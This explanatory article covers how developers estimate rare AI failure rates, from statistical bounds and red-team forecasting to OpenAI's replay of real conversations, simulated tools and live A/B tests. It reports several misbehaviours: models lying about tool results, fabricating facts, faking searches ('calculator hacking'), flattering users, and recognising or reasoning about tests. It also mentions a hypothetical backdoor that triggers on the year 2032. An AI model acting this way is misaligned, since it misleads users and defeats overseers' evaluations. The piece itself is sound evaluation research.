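One reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way, but it does not show how often it will. As Jones and colleagues point out, a determined search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place.

A test with no failures has the opposite problem, since the failure may simply be too rare to have appeared. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

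(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | up to 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | up to 300 |
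| 300 million | 0.000001% | up to 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero in every row, but 10,000 trials without a failure are not enough to tell a system that never fails from one that fails 30,000 times a day.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, as the model grader in the previous section's example did, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 60,000 failures a day after 10,000 trials. Paraphrases weaken the bound further, for the reason given earlier. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 close variants of each of 100 prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

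For rare failures, the expected number and the chance of seeing any are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output with probability one in a million. That is one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. (Their footnote treats the two as equal.)

### Why red-team prompts break the bound

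The 3/n bound applies only if the trials are a random sample of the uses the developer wants to make a claim about. Red-team prompts are not a random sample, because testers choose prompts they think are likely to cause failures.

Suppose questions about drug doses make up 0.1% of the prompts users send a chatbot but half of a red team's prompts. The chatbot gets 10% of them badly wrong and fails on one in 100,000 other prompts. The red team will see failures on about 5% of its prompts, while users will see them on 0.011% of theirs. At 100 million prompts a day, that is still 11,000 failures, so the finding is important, but nobody could have calculated that number from the red team's results alone. A tester who knew how common dosage questions were could correct for the difference, but usually nobody knows how common an unusual, newly invented prompt is in real use.

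A red-team test that finds no failures is stronger evidence than a clean result on ordinary prompts only if the red-team prompts were harder in every way that matters. Ten thousand failed attempts to extract dangerous instructions don't establish an upper limit on how often the system encourages a delusion during a long, friendly conversation. The attempts are also rarely independent, because a good tester reads each reply before deciding what to try next.

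Automated searches also show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Two queries can carry very different risks even if the model refused both. If a tester sends each query 10,000 times, one might produce a harmful reply 50 times and the other never. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

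They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate p by sampling many replies. In most of their experiments, though, they picked one specific harmful answer and computed the probability that the model would write it. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling.

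Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. A developer can estimate Q(100) and, less reliably, Q(1,000) from 1,000 test queries. For a product that will receive 100,000 queries, the developer needs Q(100,000), which 1,000 test queries are too few to measure directly.

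To reach it, they convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores they expect

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend it to S = 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. The theory allows three types of tail, and only the Gumbel type gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption of a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, so their experiments have to show whether it holds.

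In practice, a straight line means that the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

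A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure one time in ten.

Risk can also build up without any single high-risk query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is again about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found that it could be high even when no individual query had a high probability of producing the behaviour.

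### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues divided their generated queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Using two Claude models and their base models, they forecast the highest p in each deployment and compared it with the actual value. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

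The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so some of these misses would make little practical difference. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error before a release, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

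The results were better in a smaller and more realistic experiment, which sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply containing a key word from the dangerous answer. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt in 100,000 ways and forecast how likely a model was to choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But a model's answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what it would do in a real task.

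Red teams can use the forecasts to plan a search. In one experiment, a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between a cheap model that would write many attacks and an expensive one that would write fewer but better ones. The forecast was right about which model to use 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a product. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one odd query in the test set can also shift the forecast considerably. The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million uses a day means extending the line across five.

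### Later tests and other methods

Work from 2026 has improved the measurement of p but raised doubts about the straight line.

Angell and colleagues developed a method that doesn't rely on one specific harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity to make it more willing to comply, sample replies from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

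Testing each request only once can miss many failures. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once. When each was asked 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer. Grading mistakes could inflate the 74%, since a grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe. However, the same grader flagged none of the 10,000 replies for about 82% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so such mistakes probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

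Angell and colleagues then used their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the "deployment" was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set and the random split will have put rewordings of the same request on both sides.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the original forecast on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size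 of the test set. The models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, and an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm. They also did not repeat the experiment for dangerous substances. Still, the forecast underestimated the risk every time, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Extrapolating from the highest scores can fail in at least two ways. The tail may curve, so that the highest scores rise faster than the line, or real use may include a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

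Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But when they left out a safeguard and used the same split of test and deployment prompts throughout, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

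The mix of prompts that real users send is unknown, so Eshra and colleagues define their own. They turn random numbers into strings of words, so they know exactly how likely each prompt is, and then search in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the prompts, and 30% of those left after two stages produce the behaviour, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. They present the results as a way to compare models and make no claim about rates in deployment, where users do not type random strings.

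Other researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs by looking inside the model. Wu and Hilton compared such methods on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. If an underestimate is much worse than a false alarm, a method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice.

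In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of today's conversations, however large, would contain the trigger. Hilton thinks examining a model's internals offers more hope of catching such a case than testing from outside, but his team's experiments so far have used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

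## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Users' conversations with a chatbot's current model can supply a random sample of ordinary use, unlike a red team's prompts. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses these conversations to forecast how often each kind of failure will occur after the next release, and OpenAI can later compare the forecast with the actual rates.

### The five steps

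Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to replace it with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI first draw users' messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. For example, if someone asked for a recipe, objected to an ingredient and then asked for a shopping list, and the objection was chosen, they would keep the request, GPT-5.2's recipe and the objection.

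GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, which no user sees, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list, finalizes the grading instructions for every item, and has a grader model count how often each behaviour occurs. OpenAI uses these rates to forecast how often the behaviours will occur after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same grader model counts them in real conversations.

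In symbols, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behaviour when model X replies to openings from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate once people are using X. The forecast for GPT-5.4 uses r(5.4 → 5.2) to estimate r(5.4).

The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out whatever the user would have said back to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

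### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The trial used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to be working in the background.

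A forecast like this is worth the effort only if it is more accurate than simpler ones. Williams and colleagues compared it with forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult "Challenging Prompts", described earlier. They converted scores on these prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, which is very little data. They also compared the simulation with the assumption that each behaviour would be as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

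They registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered new forecasts. They first looked at the real outcomes on 21 April. They therefore made the forecasts in their main analysis without seeing the outcomes, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding on the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

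### More common or less common

Even knowing only whether a behaviour will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Across three releases and the nine categories that the difficult prompts also cover, the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7.

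Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed at zero and could not show a change in either direction. This is a weakness of a fixed test, but it affects only one category. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four.

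The tables in Williams et al. also cover 14 smaller changes. The simulation was right about 8 of them and the difficult prompts about 9, so neither did much better than chance.

### Forecasting the rate itself

According to OpenAI, the simulation's forecasts across the GPT-5 series had a median error of 1.5 times, meaning that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as a few of the GPT-5.4 results show (rates per 100,000 replies):

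| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation successfully forecast the rise in lying about tools, which tripled, and came within 5% of the new rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the rate more than tripled. Sampling error can't explain a difference this large. In 200,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the real rate would produce about 70 cases and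 the forecast rate would produce three.

Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. Across all 20 categories, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 times for the simulation and about 1.5 times for the no-change assumption as well. The preregistered test compared them with a score called the negative log-likelihood. If K of N real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the score is

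−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To judge whether an average difference could be due to chance, the researchers reversed the signs of the category differences in every possible combination and counted how many combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did. About 66% did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that the simulation is more accurate.

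Three categories determined this result. The simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools, lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a large relative error on a rare one, such as extremism, barely affects it. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large relative errors, so the test is a poor match for their purpose, though they chose it before seeing the outcomes.

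The p-values also changed considerably as the researchers revised their work:

| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One correction changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000, which had been entered by mistake, to 267.7. The mistake had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The other correction fixed a programming error that had weakened the difficult prompts. Because the researchers had seen the outcomes before either correction was made, they advise against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

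OpenAI puts more emphasis on the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8. Developers most need to know about large changes. But the no-change assumption is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. Among the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was closer in only three.

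A forecast can also match the rate measured in deployment when the graders are wrong, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they miss half of all cases both times, the numbers still agree. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a low score for hateful content on the difficult prompts turned out to come from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. A grader that counted such translations as violations would inflate both the forecast and the measured rate.

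### Finding behaviour nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking is also the audit's only success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of simulated replies would have found it before that release. They ran this test after the release, when they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations after release found nothing new, as predicted. This rules out a new behaviour above 0.003% only if the audit never misses one that occurs ten times or more. The researchers assumed that it never does, and calculator hacking is the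 only new behaviour they have seen it find.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated software differs from the real product, or because GPT-5.2's conversations differ from those people go on to have with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once these existed:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

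In the first bracket, the numerator and denominator use the same model and conversations, so any difference comes from the software. In the second, only the choice of conversations changes. The two errors can partly cancel. If the software halves the rate of some behaviour and the older conversations raise it by 60%, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of the true rate, which looks quite good.

The largest errors came mostly from the software. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

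The figure of 2.5 is also encouraging given the worry that GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies in the replayed conversations and that users had adapted to its habits. The second bracket includes both effects, which were modest for this release but could easily be larger with a bigger jump between models.

The age of the conversations may also matter. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, while the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models. OpenAI changed system prompts during those periods, so users were not the only cause of this variation, but Williams and colleagues now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

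### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replaying real conversations is appealing partly because they contain few signs of a test.

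Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read complete transcripts and labeled each as real use or a test. A monitor model checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment. Another monitor looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the model's work.

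| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

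Scheming means pursuing hidden goals, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms on real conversations came mostly from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model may label a transcript as a test without acting on that judgement. The detector recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, yet GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of them, and recognising a competition problem gives a model little reason to answer differently. Recognition and behaviour seem more closely connected in the alignment tests. A monitor rated how much metagaming had influenced the model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 73 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.05 in the simulation. These ratings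 are still one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Measuring the effect on behaviour would require removing the signs of a test, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results.

The simulated and real conversations also differed slightly. The gap between 5.4% and 5.1% is small, but with samples of more than 200,000 it is unlikely to be due to chance, and its cause is unclear. More importantly, GPT-5.2 was replying to openings from its own conversations. When OpenAI uses the method before a release, the candidate continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might recognise that those replies are not in its own style. These results don't cover that situation. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and neither monitor would detect that.

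Ivanov, an outside researcher, has built alignment tests that he reports are indistinguishable from real use. He argues that a model's behaviour in tests still shows how it behaves elsewhere, even if it always suspects it is being tested, as long as it cannot tell tests from real use. By that standard, the similarity of the first two rows matters more than how low the numbers are.

### Agents and simulated tools

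Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. An agent that edits code may call hundreds of them, and each result depends on files, servers and network connections that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI can rarely rebuild all of that. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues use another model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes what the command would probably have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, so a command identical to one in that session got the same result, including any temporary network failure. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some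 commands, a database of past tool calls that showed typical results, and read-only access to some network services.

To check the realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the extra aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a different model might detect flaws that it misses. The researchers had also refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, though they strengthened the judge as well.

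When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, roughly within the error bars. The method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. OpenAI included a section on replayed internal coding sessions in the GPT-5.5 system card. The method will probably work less well when a new model approaches a task quite differently from the old one, because the original session then contains few of the results the simulator needs.

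### What outside testers can do without the logs

Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests because users' conversations are private and OpenAI does not share them. OpenAI describes its work with outside testers as independent evaluations of major risks, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Through this work, outside testers can learn a lot about what a model can do, but much less about how often it misbehaves with ordinary users.

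WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a possible substitute. Its participants agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models and compared the resulting failure rates with the real ones. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using them to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones but too rough for close comparisons.

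Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The old conversations even led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking at about its real rate, although no model in 2023 behaved that way. But the data is limited. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For six behaviours linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, they put the errors at about 37 times those for other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight categories in that average are these agent-related behaviours. The two figures were probably averaged differently, but either way WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave.

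Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with artificial conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Petri tests for serious misconduct and WildChat consists of everyday chat, so both rankings may reflect a general difference in quality between models. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order,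 but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

No independent group appears to have replicated the main forecasts, and a full replication would need OpenAI's logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 cases out of 13) but omits the failed comparison with no change, and it states without qualification that the model does not realise it is being tested. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the failed test and its own mistakes, which is how outsiders know about them. Other companies could run the same check on their own traffic, which would also show whether WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations, works for their models.

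### Conversations missing from the sample

OpenAI replays only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Before replaying them, it automatically removes account identifiers and other identifying details, and it publishes only totals. It excludes Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, use through other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files.

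These rules protect users but limit the forecasts to part of ChatGPT's use. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a model's failures on such subjects could be more frequent or more serious than in the sample. The sample also excludes businesses that upload contracts for analysis.

The sample contains no new uses either. If GPT-5.2 had no access to users' calendars, replaying its conversations cannot show whether a new model would cancel the wrong meeting. More recent data helps when use changes gradually, but not when a product suddenly gains a new ability. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

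### A failure once in ten million conversations

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every ten million conversations. The chance that this happens at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The simulation would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten. With 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about ten times a day after release.

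OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million behaviour at least once, according to the 3/n rule. The audit would then have to notice a single case among those 30 million. If the audit is reliable only for behaviours that occur at least ten times, as the researchers assumed, OpenAI would need about 157 million conversations. In its published experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

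Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs only in conversations on one subject, which make up one in 1,000 of the total. If the failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations on that subject, replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten failures. Multiplying one in 10,000 by one in 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in ten million. OpenAI would have to search about 100 million stored conversations to find 100,000 on the subject, but it would not have to replay the rest. LASER, an OpenAI method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select valuable data for safety tests, might make the search more efficient. OpenAI still relies on red teams to identify which subjects might produce the failure.

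## Experiments on live users, and whether test scores predict them

A replayed conversation ends with the new model's reply, so the developer can't tell whether the reply helped. To find out, the developer needs people to use the new version. Developers usually release it to more people in stages.

### Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request and answers it, but users see only the old version's answer. The developer can grade the hidden replies and check how slow, expensive or crash-prone the new version is under real traffic. A shadow run uses the software that serves the real product, so it should avoid the kind of mismatch that probably caused the largest errors in OpenAI's simulations. But it doesn't show how users would have reacted to the new version, and it becomes less realistic after the first reply, because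 the user's next message responds to the old version. Agents need extra care because a shadow copy can repeat real actions. The card-delivery agent that Gupta and colleagues built for Nubank can order a replacement card, so a shadow copy with a working version of that tool would order a second one.

Canary releases are good for catching large faults but not for measuring small ones. Nubank starts its canary releases at 1% to 5% of traffic and watches for errors, transfers to human staff and drops in satisfaction. Suppose a company with a million conversations a day sends 1% of them to a new version that fails in 2% of conversations, where the old one failed in 1%. Over a day, the company will see about 200 failures instead of 100, far more than chance would explain, and the other 990,000 conversations are unaffected. In the first hour, the counts would be about 8 and 4, a difference that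 could easily be luck.

Canary users may also differ from everyone else, for instance if the developer starts with employees or with one country. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users at random, but it needs many conversations to detect a small change. If the old version resolves 70% of support requests, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 33,000 conversations per version, by the formula used earlier for stored tasks, and somewhat more if the same people write in repeatedly.

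### How a randomised test can mislead

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the outcomes the developer measures while the experiment runs. Schultzberg uses the example of a support agent that succeeds if the customer doesn't need a human and doesn't make contact again within seven days. An experiment that ends after three days can't measure that. It may even favour a version that gives confident wrong answers, because customers leave satisfied and don't come back until day five. Some effects take months, such as users coming to rely on a chatbot for decisions they used to make themselves. A developer can look for these by keeping a small random group on the old version long after everyone else has switched to the new one.

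Stopping early also makes false positives more likely. If two versions are equally good, a developer who checks the results ten times at the 5% level and stops at the first significant difference has roughly a 19% chance of finding one.

Users' approval is easy to record but may have little to do with whether they benefit. For example, an A/B test favoured OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them. They will find out much later, if at all, whether the advice was good, and the product has no record of the outcome.

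Most A/B tests, like most offline samples, are too small to detect rare harms. If a serious harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the new version doubles that rate, the developer needs about 2.4 million conversations per version to detect the change reliably. An average can also hide harm to a minority. If a new version raises the resolution rate by 1.5 points for 98% of users but lowers it by 23.5 points for the 2% who write in a less common language, the overall rate still rises by one point.

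The usual analysis also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. Suppose a new support agent transfers 40% of its customers to human staff, compared with 20% for the old one, and all transferred customers join the same queue. During an evenly split A/B test the staff receive 30% of customers, so both groups wait longer than before and the experiment shows no difference in waiting time. After full release the staff receive 40%. Developers can reduce this problem by switching whole regions or days to one version, but then they have a few dozen regions or days to compare instead of thousands of users.

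### Models alone and people using them

An A/B test compares a new version with an old one, so it can't show whether both are worse than no chatbot at all. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home (mostly search engines and the health service's website). Participants read medical scenarios, chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

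When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

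The conversations show where the correct answers got lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The fall from the first row to the second happened partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people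 described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Some of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to match. The scoring can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because participants and models each gave only one answer there.

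Offline tests would not have predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success in naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found easy.

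The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so its models are old. The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness. Newer models would probably do better when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues don't claim to know whether people using them would also do better.

### What a release decision needs

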